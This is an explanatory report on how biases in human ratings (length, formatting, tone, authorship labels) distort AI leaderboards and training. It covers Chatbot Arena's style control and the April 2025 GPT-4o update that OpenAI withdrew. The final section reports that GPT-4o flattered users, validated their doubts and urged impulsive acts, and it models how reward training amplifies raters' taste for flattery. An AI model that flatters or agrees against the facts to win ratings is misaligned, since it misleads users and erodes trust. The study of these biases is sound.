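Organisers can measure how much a rater misses by mixing in seeded items, which are answers they already know to be right or wrong. The misplaced answers in the 2023 experiment were easy seeded items. Raters who passed that test 97% of the time still missed most factual errors, so seeded items meant to test fact-checking need to include factual errors.

Organisers can measure the effect of tone by writing a confident and a hedged version of each answer and showing each rater only one version. In an invented example, one rater sees 40 wrong answers and 40 correct ones, half of each worded confidently, along with many ordinary answers whose accuracy nobody knows.

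| Wording | Wrong seeded answers missed | Correct seeded answers flagged | Ordinary answers flagged | Estimated share of ordinary answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 14 of 20 (70%) | 1 of 20 (5%) | 12% | 28% |
| Hedged | 8 of 20 (40%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 32% | 20% |

The rater misses far more errors in confident answers than in hedged ones, but also flags more correct answers when they are hedged (third column). Much of the rater's apparent skill at finding errors in hedged answers is therefore a general suspicion of hedging. We can't separate skill from suspicion in the 2023 results, because the published error rates don't show how many of the crowdworkers' flags were mistaken.

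The last column corrects for both kinds of mistake:

*estimated error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)*

The corrected error rate for confident answers is (0.12 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.70 − 0.05), or 28%. Hedged answers seem to be wrong nearly three times as often as confident ones in the rater's uncorrected marks, but after the correction the confident answers are wrong more often.

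Twenty items of each kind are too few to judge one rater. The 30-point difference in miss rates has a 95% interval from roughly 0 to 60 points. With 50 such raters, the margin of error would shrink to about 4 points either way. Seeded items are therefore better for detecting bias across the whole pool than for ranking individual raters.

The correction also depends on the quality of the seeded errors. If they are easier to spot than real ones, the estimated miss rate will be too low. Irons and colleagues asked a model for plausible but wrong answers, then edited them to match the correct ones in format and detail. For an article about a study that used camera traps, for example, the wrong answer said the study used drones with thermal cameras. A person also has to check that each seeded error is wrong, since a model told to make a mistake may not make one.

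Even a perfect correction gives only an error rate for a group of answers. That rate is enough to compare the accuracy of two models, but it does not identify which confident answers are wrong. A reward model learns from ratings of individual answers, so someone still has to check each answer.

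## Longer and better-formatted answers: votes on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, people can vote for an answer without checking any of its facts. The website, now called Arena, began in April 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and ranks language models by how often users prefer their answers. Its operators report more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes. Developers watch the rankings closely, so any cue that influences voters can also influence how developers build their models.

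### A blind comparison

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a site where a user types any request and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The user votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad", or keeps chatting until one model seems better. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The organisers also discard conversations that mention a model or its maker, because the user may have learned which model was answering before they voted.

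Hiding the names guards against status bias, as in double-blind review. Asking for a choice instead of a score also removes each user's offset, which affects both answers equally:

*A's rating − B's rating = difference in quality + (weight × difference in the cue) + noise*

A cue such as length can affect the choice between two answers unless both have the same amount of it. Two answers to the same question usually differ in length. They usually differ in layout too, because chatbots write in Markdown, a simple notation that Chatbot Arena displays as headings, bold text and lists.

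### From votes to scores

Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model a strength, β:

*log-odds that A beats B = β(A) − β(B)*

The probability that A wins is therefore 1 / (1 + e^−(β(A) − β(B))). If A's strength is 0.4 higher than B's, A wins about 60% of the time. The strengths of two models can be compared even if the models were never paired, because their results against other opponents put them on the same scale.

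Arena estimates each model's strength with logistic regression. Each vote is a row of data, with a 1 for the model on the left, a −1 for the model on the right and a 0 for every other model. The outcome is 1 if the model on the left won and 0 if it lost. The regression finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, a model with a 400-point lead has ten-to-one odds of winning, and a model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the time.

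In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four terms to the regression. They called the method style control:

*log-odds that A beats B = β(A) − β(B) + (γ₁ × length) + (γ₂ × headers) + (γ₃ × bold text) + (γ₄ × lists)*

The regression estimates each weight γ from the votes, and each feature compares the two answers. The length feature is A's length minus B's, divided by their combined length, all measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Dividing by the combined length makes a gap of 20 tokens count for more between short answers, where a reader would notice it, than between long ones, where a reader wouldn't. If A has 500 tokens and B has 520, the feature is −20/1,020, or about −0.02. If A has 20 and B has 40, it is −20/60, or about −0.33.

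The features also need a common scale to make their weights comparable, so this example measures them in standard deviations. If models A and B are equally strong, the length weight is 0.25 and A's answer is 1.5 standard deviations longer than B's, the log-odds that A wins are 0.25 × 1.5, or 0.375. A then gets about 59% of the votes, which is equivalent to a lead of 65 Elo points. If A's answers were always that much longer, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model would rate A 65 points above B even though the two are equally strong.

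Style control can separate the effect of style from a model's strength because each model's answers vary in length. If models win more often when their answers are longer than usual relative to their opponents', the regression gives length a positive weight. It then estimates how each model would do against answers of equal length and similar formatting.

### How the rankings changed

With style control, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models in the 2024 rankings, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first place. Li and colleagues found that length had the largest effect and that formatting had much smaller effects.

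In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emojis and tone to the regression. They used one of Google's Gemini models to sort answers by tone into five categories, from very negative (angry or sarcastic) to very positive (excited and highly encouraging). They then fitted the regression twice, once with all the features and once with only tone and emojis.

| Feature | Weight, all features | Weight, tone and emojis only |
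|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 | |
| Headers | 0.029 | |
| Lists | 0.020 | |
| Bold text | 0.014 | |
| Emojis | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 | 0.001 |

Length had by far the largest weight, more than five times that of any tone. Cheerful tones had larger weights when the regression left out length and formatting, probably because cheerful answers tend to be longer or more heavily formatted.

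Tone looks more important in the win rates, but these don't adjust for length or for which model wrote the answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time, though some of the models that wrote them may have been better overall. Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues think this happens when users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun and one of the two models does so.

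The near-zero weight for emojis is surprising, because *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that human evaluators strongly favour emojis, lists, links and bold text. Perhaps people like the cheerful tone that usually comes with emojis, and the emojis themselves add nothing once the regression accounts for tone.

Scale AI, which supplies training data, found a similar preference for longer answers on its own leaderboard. The company's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes an app in which people chat with a model of their choice and are sometimes offered a second answer from an unidentified model. Users can decline a comparison, but only before they see the answers. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Since 2,000 tokens is roughly 1,500 English words, many of the shorter answers may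 have left out something useful.

Scale AI controls for length, Markdown and loading time. It measures length by the plain difference in tokens, so a 20-token answer against a 40-token one counts the same as 500 against 520. The table shows how each control changed the ranks of some models. Models can share a rank if their margins of error overlap.

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Loading time only | All three |
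|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, with extended thinking | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 11 | 9 |

The two Gemini models wrote the longest answers and lost the most places when Scale AI controlled for length. OpenAI's o3 often answered without Markdown, and it gained four places in the ranking adjusted for formatting alone.

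### When length is part of the quality

A longer answer may win because it contains more useful information. If so, style control removes real quality from the score. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better.

Suppose voters don't care about length itself, but each extra standard deviation of length usually brings enough useful detail to raise the log-odds of winning by 0.25. The regression would then give length a weight of 0.25, the same as if the extra text were worthless and voters simply liked long answers. Adjusting for length would unfairly take about 43 Elo points from a model whose answers are typically one standard deviation longer than its rivals' because they are more complete. Both cases could produce the same votes, so we can't tell which is right from votes and word counts alone.

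A model that refuses a reasonable request usually gives a short answer and loses the vote. Style control attributes part of that loss to the answer's length, so the model's adjusted score is higher than it should be.

The problem is clearest with loading time. Scale AI's users preferred slower answers, and the company suggests that users may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. But some models are slow because they work through a problem before answering, and Scale AI found that this helped on difficult prompts. Controlling for loading time therefore penalises these models for time that improved their answers. Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking fell from second to seventh under that control.

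Other cues are safer to remove. In March 2026, Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that users in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. In May, Arena added a term to correct for each effect. If the site chooses at random which model goes on the left, position has nothing to do with quality, and correcting for it is harmless. The case for correcting for the company effect is less clear, because a model from the same company may continue the conversation more smoothly, which users could reasonably value.

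The weight that Arena's regression gives to length probably reflects both a bias towards longer answers and a preference for the information they contain. If so, ordinary scores are too high for wordy models and style-controlled scores are too low, so a fair score lies between them. Arena appears to use style control by default for ordinary chat. In August 2025 it switched its leaderboard for web-search answers back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, explaining that style affected votes on those answers differently.

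### Padding without new content

To measure how much people reward length itself, researchers have to add words without adding information. Goldberg and colleagues did this with peer reviews in the NeurIPS 2022 experiment described in the first section. They chose ten papers in areas that many volunteers knew well, and padded one randomly chosen review of each. They copied existing text, turned box headings into introductory sentences, and wrote out answers to multiple-choice questions, such as the paper's rating.

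The evaluators had all been reviewers or area chairs for other papers at the conference. They had not seen these reviews before and did not know that the researchers were studying length.

The original reviews scored an average of 3.73 out of 7, and the padded ones 4.29. Goldberg and colleagues also compared every evaluator who saw the padded version of a review with every evaluator who saw the original. The padded version got the higher score in 64% of these pairs (95% interval 60% to 69%), counting each tie as half. A figure of 50% would mean that length had no effect.

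| Question | Scale | Increase with padding | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 7 points | 0.56 | below 0.0001 |
| Covers everything required | 5 points | 0.83 | below 0.0001 |
| Gives constructive feedback | 5 points | 0.37 | 0.001 |
| Supports its claims | 5 points | 0.31 | 0.001 |
| Understands the paper | 5 points | 0.25 | 0.04 |

All four narrower results remained significant after a correction for testing several questions. Coverage probably rose most because the padding put more text in each box, and a hurried evaluator could mistake a full box for a complete answer. But repeating a summary doesn't provide evidence for a reviewer's claims, so the higher marks for support look like another halo effect.

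An increase of 0.56 points is large compared with the real differences between reviews. Goldberg and colleagues used ordinary evaluations from the same conference to estimate that review quality had a standard deviation of about 0.76 points (a variance of 0.581). Padding therefore raised scores by about three quarters of a standard deviation, which would lift an average review above roughly 77% of the others. The effect may be even larger relative to real differences in quality, because the estimated variance includes any preference for longer reviews that evaluators share.

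Experience did not clearly reduce the effect of padding, which raised the scores that area chairs gave by 0.39 points and those that reviewers gave by 0.58. With only 124 area chairs, chance could easily explain the difference.

The trial's evaluators were volunteers who knew they were taking part in research, and nothing depended on their scores. They might have read more carefully if the scores had decided who received an award. They also knew the papers less well than the original reviewers did, and may have found it harder to recognise copied text. The trial used only ten reviews, too few to show much about how the effect varies from one text to another.

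It still partly answers the main objection, because it shows that people can reward length when the extra words add nothing new. An earlier survey at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, could not show this, because the longer reviews that authors rated as slightly more helpful may really have been better.

We can't tell from the trial how much of the weight Arena voters give to length is bias. Each evaluator saw only one version, while Arena users see two answers side by side and might spot the padding more easily. A chatbot's extra paragraphs are also rarely pure repetition. But Arena users vote without detailed instructions, and many probably read less carefully than a scientist evaluating a review.

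Li and colleagues hoped to run randomised trials on Arena itself. Formatting would be the easiest cue to test, since the site could display some answers with Markdown and others as plain text without changing a word. Length would be harder to test, because someone would have to shorten or pad each answer and check that the content stayed the same. If the trials did find a preference for formatting, it would not always be a mistake, since a numbered list can make instructions easier to follow.

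### Tuning a model to the voters

Voters' preference for style matters more once developers start building models to satisfy it. In April 2025, Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena, although many users thought it worse than models ranked below it. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* gives a likely reason: Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the one it released.

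The site said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human preferences (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The site also published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons so that people could judge for themselves, and added the released version. When Chen and colleagues controlled for style and tone that month, the experimental version dropped in the ranking. By September 2025, the site, then called LMArena, had a policy of listing only generally available models.

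That rule stops a company from ranking one model and releasing another, but the company can still tune the model it releases. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Arena in the month before it released Llama 4. Companies could test several versions and publish only the best score. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and Arena has an interest in defending its rankings.

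Choosing the best of many scores partly rewards luck. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069. Arena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlapped. A 17-point gap between identical models is unremarkable, but a company that publishes only the higher score still benefits from it.

Singh and colleagues and Arena disagree about the size of this benefit. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, though elsewhere they give about 50 points for 20 versions. Arena objected that such figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also said the gain disappears as new users vote.

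Arena is right that new votes remove the effect of luck, but a company may also find a version that voters really prefer. Suppose it tests 27 versions, and each score has a standard error of 11 points, about the same as in the test with identical models. If the versions are equally appealing, the best score will be about 22 points too high on average, and new votes will remove all of that excess. If their true appeal varies with a standard deviation of 15 points, the best score will be about 37 points above the average version's strength. New votes will remove about 13 of those points, but the other 24 will remain.

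The remaining 24 points could come from better answers, or from longer and friendlier ones. Arena's operators said, in a statement quoted by The Decoder, that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". That is reasonable if the aim is to please users, but tuning for votes can make the ranking less useful for finding the most capable or accurate model, even when every vote is sincere.

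Companies can also train on Arena's data, since those that connect their models to the site receive the prompts that users send to those models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. They also trained models with different shares of Arena data while keeping the amount of training fixed. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

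Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much with human voters. AI judges have their own formatting preferences, as a later section explains. But the model benefited little elsewhere, which suggests that much of the gain was specific to Arena's kind of question or to the judge's preferences.

Since September 2025, Arena has marked the scores of models it tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. The new votes should remove most of the luck from the scores, but the new voters will share the old voters' tastes. Style control can reduce the reward for length and formatting, but a developer who tests enough versions will also select for cues that style control leaves out, such as agreeing with the user, even without knowing which cues voters respond to.

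## Answers labelled as written by a human or by AI

Arena's users vote before they learn which models wrote the answers, so we can't tell from their votes how knowing the models' names would affect them. Researchers have often tested a simpler label, "human" or "AI". Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues (2025), in *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content*, asked people to choose between a person's answer and a chatbot's, and told about half of them which was which.

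### A small shift when people knew the source

The researchers took 25 popular questions from Quora and Stack Overflow, such as "What started WWII?" and how to undo a change in the programming tool Git. Each question had one human answer and four AI answers, from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. Participants saw up to five questions, each with the human answer and one of the AI answers. The researchers randomly assigned 401 of the 846 participants to see the true source of each answer and the other 445 to see the answers without labels.

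Without labels, participants chose the human answer over the AI answer in 588 of 2,006 comparisons (29%). With labels, they chose it in 583 of 1,773 (33%). If every choice was independent, the 95% interval for this 3.6-point increase runs from about 0.6 to 6.5 points. But most participants made several choices, and a correlation of only 0.13 between one person's choices would widen the interval enough to include zero.

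*Users Favor LLM-Generated Content* reports the shift as statistically significant. However, it calculates standard errors by grouping participants by gender, and two or three groups are too few for that method to be reliable. The same problem affects its finding that the shift was larger among men and programmers. People who knew the source still chose the AI answer two thirds of the time, although the paper's title continues "Until They Know It's AI" and HSE's *How Do People Perceive AI-Generated Content?*, a summary from the university that funded the work, describes a "strong bias".

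Many participants probably skimmed the answers. The two answers to each question came to nearly 600 words, and the average participant finished the whole survey in 6.6 minutes. Someone in a hurry may rely on a label more than a careful reader would, or may not notice it.

### Swapped labels and creative writing

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, found a larger effect with literary texts. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells the same trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They chose 30 of these in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. 556 people each compared five pairs and picked the passage that better matched the intended style. One group saw no labels, one saw true labels, and one saw swapped labels, with GPT-4's text under Queneau's name.

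| Experiment | AI text chosen, no labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parshakov and colleagues | 70.7% (68.7 to 72.7) | 67.1% (64.9 to 69.3) | not tested |
| Haverals and Martin | 55.3% (52.1 to 58.5) | 47.8% (44.6 to 51.0) | 61.5% (58.4 to 64.6) |

The brackets give 95% intervals. On Arena's Elo scale, true labels lowered the AI texts' ratings by about 29 points in the first experiment and 52 in the second, while swapped labels raised them by 44. The difference between true and swapped labels was 13.7 percentage points, with an interval from about 9 to 18.

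Part of that difference may be status bias. The human label named Queneau, a celebrated author, so raters may have deferred to him much as reviewers deferred to Vernon Smith. Haverals and Martin also tried neutral labels, but only on AI judges.

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. Each participant read a piece of creative writing and was told it came from an AI or, in nearly all the experiments, from "a participant in a prior study", so a writer's fame explains less here. The AI label usually lowered ratings, though not on every measure in every experiment. To check that poor AI writing wasn't the cause, the researchers put the same labels on five prizewinning human stories. According to their *Online Appendix*, the AI label lowered the stories' appeal by 0.39 points, as did a label saying that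 a person had written them using AI.

People can prefer AI-written stories and still rate a story lower when it is labelled as AI-written. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University gave 1,682 people short stories with true or false labels. Participants rated the AI's stories 6% higher for quality and 8% more engaging, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026). But Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* reports that stories labelled as human-written scored better, whoever had written them. University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes an earlier experiment that found the same effect of the label.

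Other experiments suggest that the effect of an AI label is limited. Rae (2024), in *The effects of perceived AI use on content perceptions*, labelled human-written news, travel and health content and jokes as the work of a person, a person with AI assistance, or an AI. People thought less of the creator when they believed AI was involved, but their judgements of the content did not change. Martin Abel and Reed Johnson gave people half of a story by GPT-4, telling some that an AI had written it and others that the author Jason Brown had. Abel reports that the AI label lowered ratings but did not change how long people spent reading, or how much they would pay or work to finish the story. Ratings may therefore exaggerate the label's effect on what people will read.

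### Lower marks for AI or higher marks for people

Suppose that, compared with no label, a human label adds *h* points to a rating and an AI label removes *a* points. An experiment that shows the same text under one label or the other measures only the sum, *h* + *a*. Raj and colleagues call their result a penalty, but without an unlabelled group they can't rule out that *a* is zero and the whole difference comes from the human label raising ratings.

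Comparing pairs of texts can't separate the benefit of a human label from the penalty of an AI label, even with an unlabelled group. If a human label raises a text's rating by *h* and an AI label lowers it by *a*, correct labels change the gap between the human and AI texts by *h* + *a*, and swapped labels change it by the same amount in the other direction. The shifts of 52 and 44 Elo points fit this pattern. To separate the two effects, researchers have to collect ratings of single texts under a human label, an AI label and no label.

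Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, tested how authorship labels affect people's ratings of comments on news articles. They assigned each of 505 people to one of five conditions, four with a label and one without, and asked each person to rate the logic of 32 comments from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional.

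| Label | Average rating of flawed comments |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| None | 2.40 |

In this experiment *h* is 0.95 and *a* is slightly below zero, so the human label raised ratings and the AI label did not lower them. But comments without a fallacy got similar ratings under every label. A fixed bonus for human authors would have raised those ratings too, unless they were already near the top of the scale. More likely, people who believed a person had written the comments checked less carefully for mistakes. They also finished about three minutes sooner than the others, who took 28 minutes on average.

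Parshakov and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Zhang and Gosline with a similar pattern. Naming a human expert raised ratings of persuasive texts, while knowing that AI was involved made little difference.

The size of the effect in the fallacy experiment is surprising, and someone should repeat the experiment. The unlabelled group may not be a neutral baseline, as with the anonymous version of Smith and Inoua's paper. If its members had assumed that ordinary people wrote the comments, their ratings should have been close to those under the human label. Either they suspected AI, or being told that a person wrote something affects readers more than assuming it does.

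The result may not extend to fiction. Nahar and colleagues found that work credited to a person "with AI assistance" kept the full human bonus, but Raj and colleagues found that a similar description lowered ratings as much as the AI label did. Readers of a story may mind AI involvement for its own sake, in which case *a* would be above zero.

### Missing experiments on model names

Experiments that vary the name of the model or company shown to human raters seem to be rare, if any exist. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) swapped the names ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but its raters were AI models, so it can't show how people would respond. Experiments that label answers as human or AI can't show this either, because someone who distrusts all AI writing might treat every company alike, while an enthusiast might care a great deal about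 which company made a model.

Arena could run the experiment easily. It would show some users the true names before they vote, others the names swapped, and the rest no names. Detecting a shift from 50% to 53.6%, about the size Parshakov and colleagues found, would take roughly 3,000 votes in each group, a tiny share of what the site collects. Swapping the names would deceive users, but the site could tell them afterwards and leave their votes out of the ranking.

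### Recognising a model without its name

Until someone measures the effect of model names, hiding them is the safer choice, but it doesn't always work. A user can ask a model who made it, or the model's name may appear in an answer unprompted.

Arena discards conversations that mention a model or its maker. This removes obvious leaks of a model's identity, but also some harmless conversations, such as a question about the history of OpenAI. It doesn't catch users who recognise a model without mentioning it or its maker. Regular users may recognise a model by its layout (o3 often uses no Markdown, for example), common phrases, way of refusing requests or speed.

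In Weisberg's follow-up test, readers shown one human story and one AI story on the same theme could not tell which was which, but those who said they were more familiar with AI did noticeably better. Telling two chatbots apart is probably harder, but Arena reveals the models' names after every vote, so frequent voters get plenty of practice.

Even a few such voters can affect a ranking. Suppose that one voter in 20 recognises a model and always votes for it, and the others split evenly between it and an equally good rival. The model then wins 52.5% of the votes, a lead of about 17 Elo points. Collecting more votes won't shrink this advantage.

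A site could estimate how often voters recognise the models by asking a random sample of voters to guess which models they are judging, just before it reveals the names. Guesses no better than chance would suggest that few voters recognise them. If the guesses were better than chance, the site could check whether people who recognised a model voted for it unusually often. That pattern wouldn't prove bias, though, because people who recognise models may be frequent users with different tastes.

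Recognition also matters for the human-or-AI experiments. If half of the participants in Parshakov and colleagues' unlabelled group had already worked out which answer was the AI's, labels would have given them no new information. The effect on people who didn't know would then be about 7 points instead of 3.6.

### When the source belongs in the rating

An answer's source is sometimes part of what a reader is judging. One of the 25 questions asked how good Ozempic is for weight loss and added, "What is your review?" A person who has taken the drug can answer from experience, unlike a chatbot. Another question asked how to undo a Git commit, and the right command works whether a person or a chatbot provides it.

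Accountability can matter when a reader can't check the answer. A doctor may face consequences for signing bad advice, so a patient has some reason to trust advice that a doctor has signed. But the signature doesn't make the explanation any clearer or more complete. Originality matters when a rating is meant to give credit. Queneau deserves credit for the idea of retelling one story in 99 styles, while GPT-4 was following instructions based on that idea. Haverals and Martin asked only which passage matched a style better, and that doesn't depend on who had the idea.

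Raters don't seem to separate judgements to which authorship is relevant from those to which it isn't on their own. In one of their experiments, Raj and colleagues asked some people to judge a text's artistry and others to judge its objective quality and coherence. Authorship is arguably relevant to artistry, but the AI label lowered ratings about equally in both groups. The researchers think the label lowers ratings by making a text seem less authentic, since the effect usually disappeared once they controlled for authenticity ratings. But the same person rated both authenticity and appeal, so a halo effect could have lowered both, which weakens this evidence.

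A rater could defend using the label as statistical discrimination if AI answers tended to be worse. In the experiment by Parshakov and colleagues, however, people who saw no labels preferred the AI answer 71% of the time, so by their judgement an AI label would usually mark the better answer. Disclosure still made people less likely to choose it. The best defence is that AI answers may contain errors that a quick reader misses. If so, the rater should check the facts, because a label can't identify which answers are wrong.

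### Rating first and learning the source later

Hiding the source throughout is enough when the source is irrelevant, as it usually is when raters compare two models' answers. When the source matters, organisers can collect a blind rating first, then disclose the source and ask for a second rating. Reviewers of Hubble Space Telescope proposals similarly rank the proposals before looking at each team's expertise.

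Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, used this order with 261 people in Japan. Participants read a text and rated its supposed author, were then told that AI had generated or edited some percentage of it, and rated the author again. The percentage varied at random from 0 to 100, although AI had written all the texts. Ratings of trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability generally fell, most of all for social and personal writing, such as letters. This is reasonable if readers value a thank-you letter partly for the effort behind it. Participants rated the author, so the results don't show that anyone thought the text itself was worse.

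Asking the same person to rate a text twice removes differences between people, but some participants will defend their first rating, and others will assume that the researchers expect a change. The 0% level helps, because any change after learning that AI wrote none of the text can't be a reaction to AI involvement. Nakano and colleagues also disclosed the source after each of four texts, so participants knew what the study was about before they read the second. Collecting all the blind ratings before disclosing anything would avoid this.

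Organisers should keep the blind and labelled ratings separate. A reader might give a medical answer 6 out of 7 for clarity and completeness, then learn that no doctor had checked it and decide not to rely on it. Averaging the two judgements would hide both the quality of the answer and the reason for rejecting it. Organisers should use the blind rating to rank models or train new ones to write better answers.

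## Models trained on biased ratings: flattery and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers use ratings to train models as well as to rank them, so a bias in the ratings can become part of how a model behaves. In late April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it was too sycophantic. Sycophancy means flattering users, or agreeing with them when the facts don't justify it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

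### An update that users liked

OpenAI first trains a model to imitate good answers, then improves it with reinforcement learning. The second stage uses several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape what the model learns. The April update combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

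The update generally did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed datasets. OpenAI then gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Some of the in-house experts who try out each model before release said its behaviour felt slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, though, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but its release process included no test for sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the users' response than to the experts' concerns and released the update.

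The A/B test was a weaker check than it seemed. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and how much people use the model. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, training on those ratings makes the model more flattering, and a test that uses the same ratings then counts the flattery as an improvement. Testing with more users would not have corrected this bias and would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

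OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as sycophancy and deception as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give experts' impressions more weight, let volunteers try some models early and announce even small updates. In its first account, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help if people tire of flattery, but some may remain satisfied with a model that keeps telling them they are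 right.

### Known facts and suspected causes

OpenAI knew what it had changed, how the tests had turned out and that the new model was noticeably more sycophantic, but it was much less sure of the cause. Its "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that the changes may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined. It believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs ratings had probably made the shift larger. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally.

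OpenAI could have measured the effect of the thumbs ratings by training the same update with and without them, but neither account reports such a comparison. The update is good evidence that a developer's usual tests can miss sycophancy, but without that comparison it is weaker evidence that user ratings caused the sycophancy.

Later experiments make memory a more plausible cause of the flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on messages that invited the model to agree when it shouldn't. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Like ChatGPT's memory, a profile gives the model information about the user, though the two aren't the same.

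### How a slight preference grows in training

Even a weak preference among raters can have a large effect on a trained model. Suppose raters compare two equally good answers, one plain and one flattering, and choose the flattering one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between the two answers' rewards equals the log-odds of that choice:

*reward gap = ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20*

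Training then looks for a model that earns high rewards without moving too far from the model it started with:

*objective = average reward − (β × KL divergence from the starting model)*

The KL divergence measures how much the trained model's probabilities for different answers differ from the starting model's, and is zero if they are identical. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away. The best solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For the two answers, this means:

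*new odds of flattery = old odds × e^(reward gap / β)*

If β is 0.05, the odds of flattery grow by a factor of e^(0.20/0.05), or about 55, so a model that flattered half the time would now do so 98% of the time.

The penalty is too small to prevent this. Abandoning the plain answer completely would give a KL divergence of only 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), which multiplied by β is a penalty of 0.035, while the average reward would rise by 0.10.

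| β | Model flatters, if raters choose flattery 51% of the time | Model flatters, if raters choose flattery 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 55% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 88% |
| 0.05 | 69% | 98% |

When β is 1, the model flatters as often as raters choose flattery. At lower values it exaggerates their preference.

The calculation assumes that the model can give only two answers, that the reward model has learned the raters' preferences perfectly and that training reaches the best solution. Developers also combine several reward signals, as OpenAI did. The result therefore illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict how any real model will behave.

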